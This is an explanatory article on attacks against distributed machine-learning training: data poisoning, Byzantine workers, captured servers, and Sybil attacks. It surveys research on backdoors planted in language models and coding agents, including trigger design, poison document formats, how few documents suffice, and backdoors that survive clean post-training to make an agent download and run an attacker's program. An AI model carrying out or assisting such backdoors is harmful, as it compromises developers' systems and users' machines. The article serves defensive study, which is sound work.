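# Data poisoning, Byzantine attacks and single-point-of-failure attacks on distributed machine learning training

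## How distributed training works and who the three attackers are

Distributed training means training one machine-learning model on many machines, which divide up the data, the model or both. Developers do it because large data sets and models are too big for any single machine, and sometimes because the owners of the data, such as hospitals or phone users, will not share it. The finished model depends on data that nobody has read in full, on machine reports that may be false, and on whoever combines those reports. Data poisoning exploits the data, Byzantine attacks exploit the reports, and single-point-of-failure attacks exploit the party that combines them.

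### One training step

A model is a large collection of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training changes them little by little until the model makes fewer errors on a body of examples. In the standard arrangement, which Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, set out in general form, one machine, the server, keeps the current parameters, and n other machines, the workers, each hold a share of the data. A step runs like this:

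1. The server sends the current parameters to every worker.
2. Each worker runs the model on some of its own examples, measures the error, and computes a gradient: a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction and rate of change that would reduce the error.
3. The workers send their gradients to the server.
4. The server averages the gradients, updates the parameters, and starts the next step.

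By convention a positive entry in the gradient means that the error grows as the parameter grows, so the server subtracts:

new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Here g₁ to gₙ are the workers' gradients, and the learning rate is a small factor that keeps each step short. For example, a model has a single parameter, now at 3.0, and five honest workers report gradients of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. The average is 1.0, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the parameter moves from 3.0 to 2.9.

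Such numbers could arise if the parameter is the model's guess at the average of all the records, and each worker measures error as half the squared distance between the guess and a record. The gradient is then the guess minus the average of the worker's own records. With the guess at 3.0, a worker whose records average 2.4 reports 0.6, and workers whose records average 2.2, 2.0, 1.8 and 1.6 report 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. If the workers hold equal numbers of records, the true average is 2.0, and each step closes a tenth of the gap, moving the guess from 3.0 to 2.9 and then to 2.81.

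The honest reports in this example differ by more than a factor of two only because the workers hold different data, so the server cannot treat disagreement as a sign of lying. The server also doesn't see the records behind a report, so it cannot distinguish an honest worker's gradient of 0.6 from a liar's. Real gradients are even harder to judge, since a large language model's gradient has an entry for each of its billions of parameters.

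### Three ways to arrange the machines

In a company's own cluster, one organisation owns the machines, the stored data and the code. The machines often add up their gradients among themselves instead of sending them to a separate server, but the arithmetic is the same. The company is also the central authority, the party that runs the training, combines the workers' results, controls the code and releases the model. An outsider who wants to attack the training has to break in or tamper with the data before the company collects it.

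The US standards institute NIST defines federated learning as a set of clients who jointly train a model by communicating with a server that aggregates their updates (NIST, 2025). Each client keeps its own data and sends only the updates. This protects the clients' privacy, but it also prevents whoever runs the server from inspecting the training data.

The last arrangement is pipeline parallelism, here among strangers who lend their computers over the internet. It splits the model by layers, so that each machine holds and trains one stage. Examples enter at the first stage, intermediate results pass from machine to machine, and error signals travel back in the opposite order. Each machine computes gradients only for its own layers. The output of a machine in the middle becomes the next machine's input, and there is no second output to compare it with unless the run keeps several copies of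 that stage.

### Three attackers

Data poisoning corrupts a model only by adding or changing training data, while every worker follows the training procedure. Suppose someone adds false records to the fifth worker's share and raises its average from 1.6 to 2.6. The worker calculates correctly but reports 0.4 instead of 1.4. The server's average falls to 0.8 and the parameter moves to 2.92. If nobody intervenes, training settles at 2.2 instead of 2.0. The false records may make up all of a few workers' data or a small part of every worker's data. Farhadkhani and colleagues treat both cases.

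In a Byzantine attack, the participating machines themselves misbehave. They can send any values and may coordinate them. The fifth worker could send 0.4 without holding any false records, or it could send −100, or a different false value at every step. Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that this makes the Byzantine attacker strictly stronger, because a Byzantine worker can always send what a poisoned worker would have sent. The reverse does not hold, because a poisoned worker's gradient must still follow from some set of records. If records can only lie between 0 and 5, then at a parameter of 3.0 no data set yields a gradient below −2 or above 3. The survey *From Distributed Machine Learning to Federated Learning* (2021) calls this kind of attack "model poisoning" and also rates it as more powerful than data poisoning.

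Researchers disagree about how much power to grant such an attacker. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis (2019), in *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, assume that the corrupted machines share a secret network, know the whole training set, overhear the honest workers' gradients and have unlimited computing power. They have almost no limit except that they cannot forge another machine's messages. Farhadkhani and colleagues report the objection that a real worker sees little beyond its own data and that such an all-knowing adversary is largely a fiction. The reply is that the model is deliberately pessimistic, because a method that withstands the worst behaviour also withstands milder kinds, including software bugs and defective hardware, which count as Byzantine failures too. However, a training run that fails against the all-knowing attacker may still be safe enough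 against real ones.

In a single-point-of-failure attack, an attacker secretly takes over the one party that all the others rely on. Even if all five workers report honestly and the average is 1.0, the captured server can still write 3.5. El Mhamdi and colleagues write that whoever hacks the server "can write whatever it wants to the final model". The central authority also controls the training code and the released file, so an attacker could alter either of those instead.

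| Attack | What the attacker can write to | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | The training data | Most of the data is sound |
| Byzantine attack | The messages of the workers it controls | Most workers are honest |
| Single-point-of-failure attack | The procedure itself: code, combination of results, release | The centre is honest |

The word "most" matters in the first two rows because defenders there can hope to outnumber the attacker. Farhadkhani and colleagues assume that the number of misbehaving workers, f, is less than half of the total, n, because the error can otherwise grow without limit. In the bottom row, defenders cannot rely on a majority because there is only one centre.

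Some attackers fit more than one row of the table, and the terms used in the literature don't match the rows. NIST uses "model poisoning" both for participants who send false updates in federated learning and for suppliers who slip malicious code into a model. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, counts it as poisoning when a customer hands the whole training job to an untrusted contractor and gets back a finished model. In the table, that is an attack from the centre. It is therefore more reliable to classify an attack by what the attacker can write to than by the word "poisoning" in a paper's title.

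### Where the names come from

The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes divisions of an army camped around an enemy city. The generals must agree on one plan and can communicate only by messenger, but some of them may be traitors who send conflicting orders to their colleagues. Suppose a commander orders the first of two lieutenants to attack, and the second lieutenant tells the first that the commander's order was to retreat. The first lieutenant can't tell from the messages which of them is lying. Building on this case, Lamport and colleagues showed that loyal generals can guarantee agreement only if more than two-thirds of all the generals are loyal. This limit disappears if the generals can sign their messages in a way that no one can forge.

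The same three researchers had already posed the problem, without the generals, in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. Lamport later wrote that the main reason for the 1982 paper was to give the problem its new name. He had noticed that another computer science puzzle, the dining philosophers, got much of its attention because it was told as a story. He first made the generals Albanian because he thought no Albanian was likely to be around to object, but he changed this after Jack Goldberg reminded him that some Albanians live outside Albania.

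The Byzantine generals' story fits machine learning only loosely. When a trusted server makes the decision, the honest workers do not have to agree with one another, but false reports can still distort the update. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *The Byzantine Generals’ Problem, Poisoning, and Distributed Machine Learning* (2019), El Mahdi El Mhamdi compared this to one billionaire pulling up the average income of a room. He thought the training problem was easier than the generals' in one way, because gradients have known mathematical properties and a majority of honest ones gives the server some idea of what a legitimate report looks like. He thought it was harder in another, because a gradient has millions or billions of entries and an attacker can hide in the small disagreements across them.

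NIST dates the first known data poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. Later work often starts from Biggio, Nelson and Laskov's *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012). A support vector machine is a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes. They trained one on 100 images of handwritten digits to tell, for example, a 7 from a 1. Then they added one image with a wrong label and adjusted its pixels, step by step, in the direction that most increased the classifier's errors. In the runs they presented, that single image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, well above what a wrong label alone achieved.

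The training set was so small that one image made up about 1% of it, and the attacker knew the data and the algorithm. Biggio and colleagues called full knowledge of the data generally unrealistic, though an attacker could collect a similar set instead. Their broader observation does not depend on those conditions: most learning algorithms assume that data comes from a natural, well-behaved source, and an attacker who cannot change an existing database can often still contribute to the next one.

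"Single point of failure" is a term from reliability engineering. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) uses "single failure point" for the failure of an item that brings down the system and is "not compensated for by redundancy or alternative operational procedure". The standard covers equipment failures and explicitly excludes software. *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (2019) applied the idea to the training server. It criticized earlier work on Byzantine workers for always assuming that the server was honest, and proposed replicating the server.

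The term "single-point-of-failure attack" stretches the phrase "single point of failure". A server crash stops the run and somebody notices, but an attacker who captures the server keeps the run going and delivers a plausible model. The term is less settled than "data poisoning" or "Byzantine attack". Researchers more often speak of a malicious server, a compromised aggregator or, if the tampering happened in a supplier's code or components, a supply-chain attack.

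### What the attacker wants

An attacker's goal is separate from its access. Some attackers want private information. *Truth Serum* (2022) studies an adversary who adds a little data to the training set, once, so that the model will reveal information about other people's data. Other attackers want to corrupt the model itself, either by ruining it, causing one chosen error, or planting a backdoor.

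Ruining the model means making it worse across the board. Cinà and colleagues call this indiscriminate poisoning, and NIST calls it an availability attack. In a 2008 case that NIST describes, researchers gave a spam filter training emails that were marked as spam but full of words common in legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. These attacks usually show up in ordinary performance figures, so the developer learns that something is wrong, though perhaps only after paying for the training run.

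A targeted attack tries to make the model commit one particular mistake, such as classifying a certain malicious file as harmless, without changing the rest of its behaviour. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the attack because the test set probably doesn't include that file. Even if the file were one of 10,000 test cases, the error would lower the measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

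A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a word, a string or a situation. NIST credits the first backdoor poisoning attack to BadNets, a 2017 project that added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The model learned to link the patch with that class, so it assigned images with the patch to that class. Besides poisoning data, an attacker can insert a backdoor through the supply chain, as *Truth Serum* notes.

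A backdoor is useful only to someone who can later include its trigger in the model's input. Researchers measure how well a backdoor works by its attack success rate, the share of tests with the trigger in which the model does what the attacker wanted. A developer who does not know the trigger cannot run those tests and can test the model only on clean inputs. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a backdoored model keeps its high accuracy on clean inputs.

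## Listing who could attack a given training run

Tests on clean inputs can miss a backdoor, so a developer should ask before training starts who would be able to plant one. An inventory answers this in three steps:

1. List everything that enters the run: training data, gradients, activations (the intermediate results that pipeline stages pass forward), code, checkpoints (saved copies of the model from which training can start or resume) and the released weights, meaning the final parameters.
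2. Next to each item, write down everyone who can change it.
3. Next to each of those people or machines, write down who else could notice a false entry and would have the evidence to contradict it.

Step 2 sorts the attackers into the three families by whether they can write only to the data, to workers' messages, or to what the centre controls (the shared code, the combined result and the released file). Step 3 helps to rank them, because a false entry is more dangerous when no second party can contradict it.

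A 2026 survey, *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues), also lists labels, participants' identities and audit logs as things to protect. Logs need protection because anyone who can edit them can remove the evidence of an attack.

A developer has to redo the list of possible attackers whenever a released model is trained again. NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), cites real poisoning incidents involving Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. In each case, the attackers sent their samples after the first release, relying on the model to keep learning.

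### Three systems

| What enters the run | Company pretraining on web text | Phone keyboard (Google's 2026 system) | Open pipeline run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Anyone who can publish on the web | Every participating phone | The data's sources and the first stage |
| Gradients and activations | The company's machines | Google's secure server hardware | Strangers |
| Code | Staff and authors of outside libraries | Google's staff, with a public record | The organisers, and each stranger on their own machine |
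| Checkpoints | Staff and any supplier of a starting model | Google's secure server hardware | The workers that hold each stage |
| Released weights | Staff | Google's staff | Whoever assembles the stages |

Data is the only item here that strangers can change without breaking in. Publishers of training sets often distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text itself, and Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. If the publisher also supplies a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint of its contents, the downloader can detect the replacement, but not a page that was already false when the publisher listed it.

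Developers cannot read all of the training data. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters would need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. One person reading a token per second would need about 350,000 years. The later training stages use example answers and human ratings, which developers often collect from large numbers of people, so even more people could poison the data. An attacker inside the company could do more damage, but far fewer people could attempt this, so data poisoning is the main threat.

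*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) examined attacks on Google's Gboard keyboard, which then had about a billion installations. Some published attacks assume control of 25% of the participants, which would mean 250 million phones. The researchers measured what smaller shares could do on standard test data when the server simply averages the updates. Accuracy on handwritten characters fell from 83.4% to 81.4% with poisoned data from 0.1% of participants, and to 73.4% with false updates from only 0.01%. At Gboard's size, those shares are a million and 100,000 phones. The experiments covered only attacks that make a model worse across the board, not backdoors. Two of the four researchers worked at Google.

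In Gboard's older system, phones computed the gradients, so a hacked phone could send a false one. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's newer system, in which phones upload encrypted training data and Google's servers compute the gradients inside trusted execution environments. This hardware shields a running program from the machine's operator and proves which program is running. A hacked phone can still upload false text but can no longer send a false gradient, so in the inventory it changes from a potential Byzantine worker to a potential data poisoner.

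Nobody can read the uploads, including the staff who run the job, so nobody can check them directly for false text. The system does use differential privacy, which adds noise and limits how much any one contribution can change the model.

The centre is also easier to check than before. A public log shows which programs may process the data, each phone consults the log before uploading, and a key service unlocks the data only for those programs. The secure hardware signs and encrypts the files from which an interrupted run resumes, so an operator cannot swap in an altered checkpoint. However, the operator can still load parameters and other information while the program runs, and the log does not record their content. Auditors can see how the program uses these inputs and confirm that it protects privacy, but the run could still produce a bad model. Daly and colleagues also acknowledge that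 current secure hardware has known weaknesses. General damage through the phones would take a very large number of them, so the central authority is now the main threat for such damage. Shejwalkar's figures do not show how few phones could plant a backdoor through text alone.

Byzantine attacks are the main threat in an **open run**, because strangers compute the activations and the error signals that travel back through the stages. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) reports that machines in current frameworks such as SWARM exchange both without verification. Several workers may hold copies of the same stage, but each processes different examples, so their outputs differ even when all are honest. Errors can also grow from stage to stage and become visible only later, which may make an honest worker look responsible.

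Dolatabadi and colleagues propose placing trusted verifier machines between the stages. Their design assumes that the first and last stages are honest, that training begins with a period in which every worker is honest, and that fewer than half of the workers in each stage are malicious. If 176 workers, the most they used, were divided evenly into 16 stages of 11, six attackers in the same stage would break the last condition, even though they would make up only 3.4% of all workers. The verifiers also belong in the inventory, because anyone who captured them could let false results through or ban honest workers.

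### One attacker posing as many workers

A limit such as "fewer than half of the workers are dishonest" applies to identities, which may be no more than accounts. In a Sybil attack, one person registers many accounts and presents them as separate workers. If an open run has 100 honest workers, someone who registers 101 accounts has a majority. One computer may be enough for this, since a worker can send invented gradients without doing any training.

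Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* that without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, one attacker can always pose as several participants, except under unrealistic conditions. Two accounts can prove directly that they are separate only by doing something that one machine could not do, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest permitted participant can therefore pass as ten participants. If the system tests newcomers one after another, the attacker can pass as any number of participants, because the same machine can solve each puzzle in turn. Letting accepted members vouch for new ones doesn't help much, since enough false members can vouch for any number of others.

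Douceur also calculated that if a system tolerates a share φ of false identities, and each attacker can present g identities, the system tolerates only a share φ/g of dishonest participants. With a limit of 40% and ten identities per attacker, that share is 4%. The exact share is slightly higher because the extra identities also enlarge the total. Among 100 participants, six attackers with ten identities each would hold 60 of 154 identities, or 39%, and a seventh would take them over 40%.

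In federated learning, an attacker may not need the extra accounts. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) points out that servers weight participants by their number or by the amount of data they declare. If the server does not check the declared amount, a participant who claims ten times as many records gets ten times the influence.

The available remedies either make false identities take more effort or bring back a central authority. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) compared voting schemes for accepting new models in a network that anyone can join. Equal votes failed once the false identities outnumbered the honest ones. Another scheme made each newcomer solve a puzzle that took five seconds of processor time, but an attacker could still create a thousand identities with only 83 minutes of processor time. Weighting votes by each member's past contributions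 worked better. Dang and colleagues warn that attackers may manipulate reputation systems, and that strong identity checks can be impractical for large fleets of devices. The health-records proposal uses a registry to admit only approved participants. This makes a limit on dishonest workers meaningful again, but whoever controls the registry can decide who takes part.

A Sybil attack gives an attacker more identities but doesn't change what each can write to, so it is not a fourth family of attacks. The attacker can use the false workers for either data poisoning or a Byzantine attack.

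### Other borderline cases

A participating hospital that corrupts its own records and then trains on them correctly is carrying out data poisoning. Someone else could also have planted the records without the hospital's knowledge. But a hospital that controls its own computer could just as easily send an invented gradient, so the inventory should list it as a potential Byzantine attacker unless something prevents that. Intel's OpenFL is designed to prevent it. According to Daly and colleagues, OpenFL runs the participants' code in secure hardware, and the server checks which code ran before accepting an update.

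Many developers start from a checkpoint that another organisation trained. If that checkpoint contains a backdoor, Vassilev and colleagues report that it can survive both further training by the new owner and additional safety training. The original cause may have been bad data in the supplier's run, but for the developer who downloads the file this is a single-point-of-failure attack, because the whole new run starts from one supplier's parameters, with no honest majority to outweigh them. A matching hash shows that the file is the one the supplier published, but not that it is free of backdoors.

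How to classify an insider depends on their permissions. Someone who can edit only one data source is a potential data poisoner, and someone who controls a few machines is a potential Byzantine attacker. Someone with access to the shared training code is in the position of the central authority. In October 2024, Fortune reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had confirmed firing an intern who allegedly "maliciously interfered" with its model training. TechNode (2024) reported that the company then sued for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), alleging that the intern had tampered with code in June and July because of a dispute over resources. ByteDance said the tampering affected a research project but no official ones. According to Marketing-Interactive, the intern denied it and blamed another intern. If several people can write to the same code and the logs don't show who made each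 change, the inventory can narrow down the suspects but cannot settle such a dispute.

### How other classifications divide the same attacks

Vassilev and colleagues divide poisoning into availability, targeted, backdoor and model poisoning. The first three labels describe the attack's result and the fourth describes its method, so a federated participant who plants a backdoor by sending a false update fits both "backdoor" and "model poisoning". Their separate list of attacker capabilities is closer to a list of who could attack. It distinguishes control of the training data, the model and the source code. However, "model control", like "model poisoning", covers both a participant who sends false updates, whom defenders may be able to outvote, and someone who tampers with the model directly, whom they cannot.

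The NIST taxonomy also leaves ordinary attacks on computer platforms to traditional cybersecurity, so a risk assessment based on it alone could omit an attacker who steals an administrator's password and replaces the released file. The taxonomy is more useful for deciding what to test, because it groups attacks by result and each result calls for different tests. It also pairs each kind of attack with known defences and their limits.

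Dang and colleagues use six classes of attack. They separate Byzantine manipulation from poisoning and backdoors, although false updates appear in both. They group Sybil attackers with free riders, who send worthless updates to collect rewards. Two more classes cover leaks of private data and theft of the model. The last covers attacks on the network and on scheduling. An attacker in this class may delay, replay or replace messages between honest machines, so an inventory that lists only the participants would miss them.

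The survey mentions that the aggregator, the party that combines the updates, may be partly compromised, but its table of attacks lists this only under privacy leaks and has no separate class for an aggregator that writes a false model. Another survey, *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems* (Wei and Liu, 2024), places Byzantine attacks at both the client and the server. The 2026 survey is most useful for choosing combinations of defences, because it records where they conflict. For example, secure aggregation protects privacy by hiding each participant's update from the server, but this also removes the information the server would need to spot a false update.

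## What an attacker can do by adding data

Data poisoning is the easiest of the three attacks to attempt, because strangers can add training data without breaking in. The harm they can do depends on how much of their text gets into the training set and how much is needed to teach the model what the attacker wants. Researchers have recently measured both for language models.

### How poisoned text gets into a training set

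Developers train a language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, most of it from the public web. In post-training, developers use a much smaller collection of example answers, ratings and practice tasks to turn the model into an assistant or an agent (a model that runs commands and uses other software).

Attackers have the most opportunity to add training data through the public web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining set. But the newer Dolma 3 takes only 0.067% of its documents from Wikipedia, so *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies comment sections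 elsewhere on the web, where anyone can add text to a page that somebody else owns.

They posted nothing on live sites. Instead, they took 181,857 saved pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies most of the text in open pretraining sets, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In the saved copies they swapped the real comments for their own and ran the pages through the tools behind Dolma 3. The program that strips a page down to its main text kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Simple rules on length, repetition and the like then let 28.8% of the pages through, a check for English passed 40.4% of those, and a quality filter passed 47.1% of what was left, so 5.5% survived all the filters. The chance that a random page carries the attacker's comment into the training set is therefore

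0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13%, about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents. The true figure may be lower, since a saved page doesn't reveal whether the site blocks automated posting, and other developers use other filters. Some routes don't work at all. Graf and colleagues repeated the analysis for automated adverts and found that the wording of the adverts never reaches the training text, because it is missing from the plain text that crawlers extract.

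Outsiders also supply much of the post-training data. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes a direct version of the attack, in which someone contributes poisoned examples to an open dataset that developers trust. Each example pairs a harmless-looking trigger with a malicious action. Souly and colleagues note that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data and that attackers could infiltrate them, though few researchers have studied how practical this would be. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security report on coding agents published by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues in November 2026, warns that poisoned datasets can lead to remote code execution, meaning that an attacker can run programs on someone else's machine. It gives the same warning about poisoned checkpoints, which are not a form of data poisoning.

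Attackers can also poison the training data of AI agents. Some developers train agents on recordings of another agent using real websites. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the recorded agent follows them, the recording goes into the training set as an example to imitate.

### How a model learns from so few examples

Each training step averages over a batch of documents, so one poisoned document in a batch of 1,000 has a thousandth of the influence on that step. The other 999 mostly don't counteract it, because they don't contain the trigger and so give the model no information about what should follow the trigger.

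Suppose that one parameter affects the model's output only when the trigger is present. Each poisoned document yields a gradient of −1 for it, and each clean document yields 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, a batch of 1,000 documents that includes one poisoned document moves the parameter by 0.1 × 1/1,000 = 0.0001. After 250 such batches, it has moved by 0.025. Clean batches don't move it, however many there are. In this simplified picture, the total movement depends on the number of poisoned documents, not on the size of the corpus.

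In real models, the same parameters serve many purposes, so training on clean text does disturb the link between trigger and behaviour. If the trigger also occurs in ordinary text, that text provides contrary examples. But larger models learn more from each example, which helps the attacker. Only an experiment can show how these effects balance.

### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues ran that experiment as a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under that assumption the attacker needs more poisoned documents as models grow, and the attack seems less practical. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

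They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of data, so the smallest corpus had 6 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

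The simple backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Each poisoned document began with some ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and random tokens. Anthropic suggests that someone might put such a trigger on a website to make models useless for reading it. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining. Many backdoors that are more harmful, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, show up reliably only after fine-tuning.

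The measure of success was perplexity, which is high when the tokens of a text are hard to predict, as they are in gibberish. Each model continued 300 clean passages with and without the trigger, and a rise in perplexity of more than 50 counted as a visible breakdown. A hundred documents were too few to backdoor any model reliably. With 250 or 500, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while the text without the trigger stayed coherent. With 250 documents, the smallest model ended with a rise of about 240 and the others with roughly 400 to 500. With 500 documents, all four sizes ended close together.

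The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training corpus for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The attack worked at least as well on the larger model, even though the poisoned share of its corpus was more than 20 times smaller.

Souly and colleagues got a similar result with a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. To save computing time, they started with a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued training it on data that was between 0.1% and 5% poisoned. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned documents had similar attack success rates, whatever percentage of the data was poisoned. Packing many poisoned documents into one batch made each of them less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates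 to learn the behaviour. When the researchers then trained for at least 1,700 more steps on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned documents.

They also tested fine-tuning, with a more harmful backdoor. It was meant to make Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with dangerous requests when the trigger followed them, and refuse them otherwise. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack success rate, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through the company's public interface, showed the same pattern. A developer therefore can't count on a large fine-tuning set to dilute the poisoned examples.

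Graf and colleagues combine the 250-document result with their own figures for web comments, and conclude that an attacker would have to try commenting on between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 poisoned ones into a corpus. Most of those pages have no comment section. If the attacker skipped them and posted successfully on all the others, about 6,300 pages would be enough. But the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them contain fewer than 10,000 words, compared with 420,000 tokens in the original experiment. Neither team tested whether 250 texts that short would work. Anthropic argues that the exact number of poisoned documents matters less to attackers than getting any into the corpus, because an attacker who could be sure of placing one page could make it longer.

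The larger gap in the experiment is that Souly and colleagues did not check whether their pretraining backdoors survive post-training. They write that they have not demonstrated an end-to-end attack.

### A backdoor that survives clean post-training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed the attack from pretraining to a finished agent. They pretrained models of the open Qwen3 design, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned each into an agent that writes command-line commands. They used only clean data for post-training, which consisted of fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score.

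The attacker in this experiment can only add text to the pretraining corpus, up to 0.1% of it, and doesn't know the model's design or how it will be post-trained. The attacker wants the finished agent to issue a command that downloads a program from the attacker's web address and runs it. The attacker can replace that program at any time, which changes what the backdoor does without further access to the model.

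Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. One was a string of rare punctuation marks, which the attacker has to plant somewhere the agent will read. The other was any file path containing the name of a particular company. People who work there might set off the backdoor themselves by including such a path in an ordinary request.

Hu and colleagues also wrote the poison in two forms, demonstrations and declarations. A demonstration is an invented conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the malicious command. A declaration is a changelog, forum answer or manual page that states the rule in ordinary prose, as if it were a fact about some computer system. They had another language model write the documents on 10,000 topics and in dozens of styles, so that little stayed constant except the link between trigger and command.

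Declarations worked far better than demonstrations. With the file path as the trigger, the attack success rate on the 4-billion-parameter agent was 92.7% for declarations and 3.2% for demonstrations. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations later overwrite the way of responding that demonstrations teach, but that nothing in post-training contradicts what declarations teach, which is closer to a belief. They did not test this possible explanation separately.

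Those rates count a request as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries. An appendix also gives the rates for a single try. For declarations at 0.1% poison, after all post-training and averaged over three runs, the results were:

| Parameters | File path, once in 32 tries | File path, single try | Rare string, once in 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
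| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The single-try figure gives the risk on any one request, while the 32-try figure is relevant to an attacker who needs only one success among many users. Some requests set off the backdoor often and others hardly ever. If every try on the 1.7-billion-parameter model had the same independent 10.9% chance, more than 97% of requests would have produced the command at least once in 32 tries, but only 51.9% did. The 32-try figure also varied between training runs, from 24.4% to 83.5% across this model's three runs and from 87.9% to 96.7% for the largest model.

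Post-training on clean data made the backdoor more effective. After pretraining, the backdoor's success rate when the prompt included the file path ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% across the three 4-billion-parameter models, because they had not yet learned the conversation format used in the tests. Fine-tuning on example answers brought the average to 92.0%, and later stages barely changed it. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could easily have approved one that became dangerous after a few more hours of training.

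Attack success rose with model size in every setting where the attack worked well, and Hu and colleagues expect frontier models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable. However, they tested only three sizes, which is weak evidence for that prediction, and Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend after clean fine-tuning. They poisoned models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters with question-and-answer pairs that praised one brand over another, for example Citroën over Renault. At 0.1% poison, the smallest and largest pretrained models both favoured the chosen brand about 19 percentage points more often than clean ones. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept 7.4 points of this increase and the largest kept 2.6. The results may differ partly because these question-and-answer pairs resemble demonstrations more than declarations. Learning a mild preference also differs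 from learning a fixed command, so both results can be right.

### Whether the number or the share matters

The small percentages in these experiments correspond to large amounts of text. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.1% is 100 million tokens, or some 500,000 documents of about 200 tokens each. Hu and colleagues also tried 0.0005%, which is 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents, on the largest model with the rare string as the trigger. The agent still produced the command at least once in 32 tries for 1.4% of requests, or on 0.07% of single tries, and never on the same tasks without the trigger. However, this was a single run, and another with twenty times as much poison reached only 0.8%, so figures this small are mostly noise.

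Souly and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned documents decides whether an attack succeeds. The main experiments by Hu and colleagues cannot test this, because every model got the same amount of poison in the same amount of text. A few extra runs used smaller corpora for the smaller models, but their results are hard to interpret. With the rare string, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8% from 50,000 poisoned documents in 40 billion tokens. In the main runs it averaged only 4.0%, with ten times as many poisoned documents and four times the share, so neither the number nor the share can explain the higher result in the extra run. That run was never repeated, so the difference may be due to chance.

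The two teams' results differ on whether 250 documents are enough. In the gibberish experiment, 250 were enough to teach one easy behaviour, measured before post-training. Hu and colleagues used 250 in five runs, covering all three sizes and both triggers, and the attack success rate after post-training was 0% in each. Their documents were shorter, so 250 of them held only about an eighth as much text as in the gibberish experiment. But even their 2,500-document run, which had slightly more poisoned text than that experiment, produced only a weak backdoor. The most likely reason is that the task was harder. The model had to learn one exact command, issue it in the right setting, and still do so after three stages of clean training.

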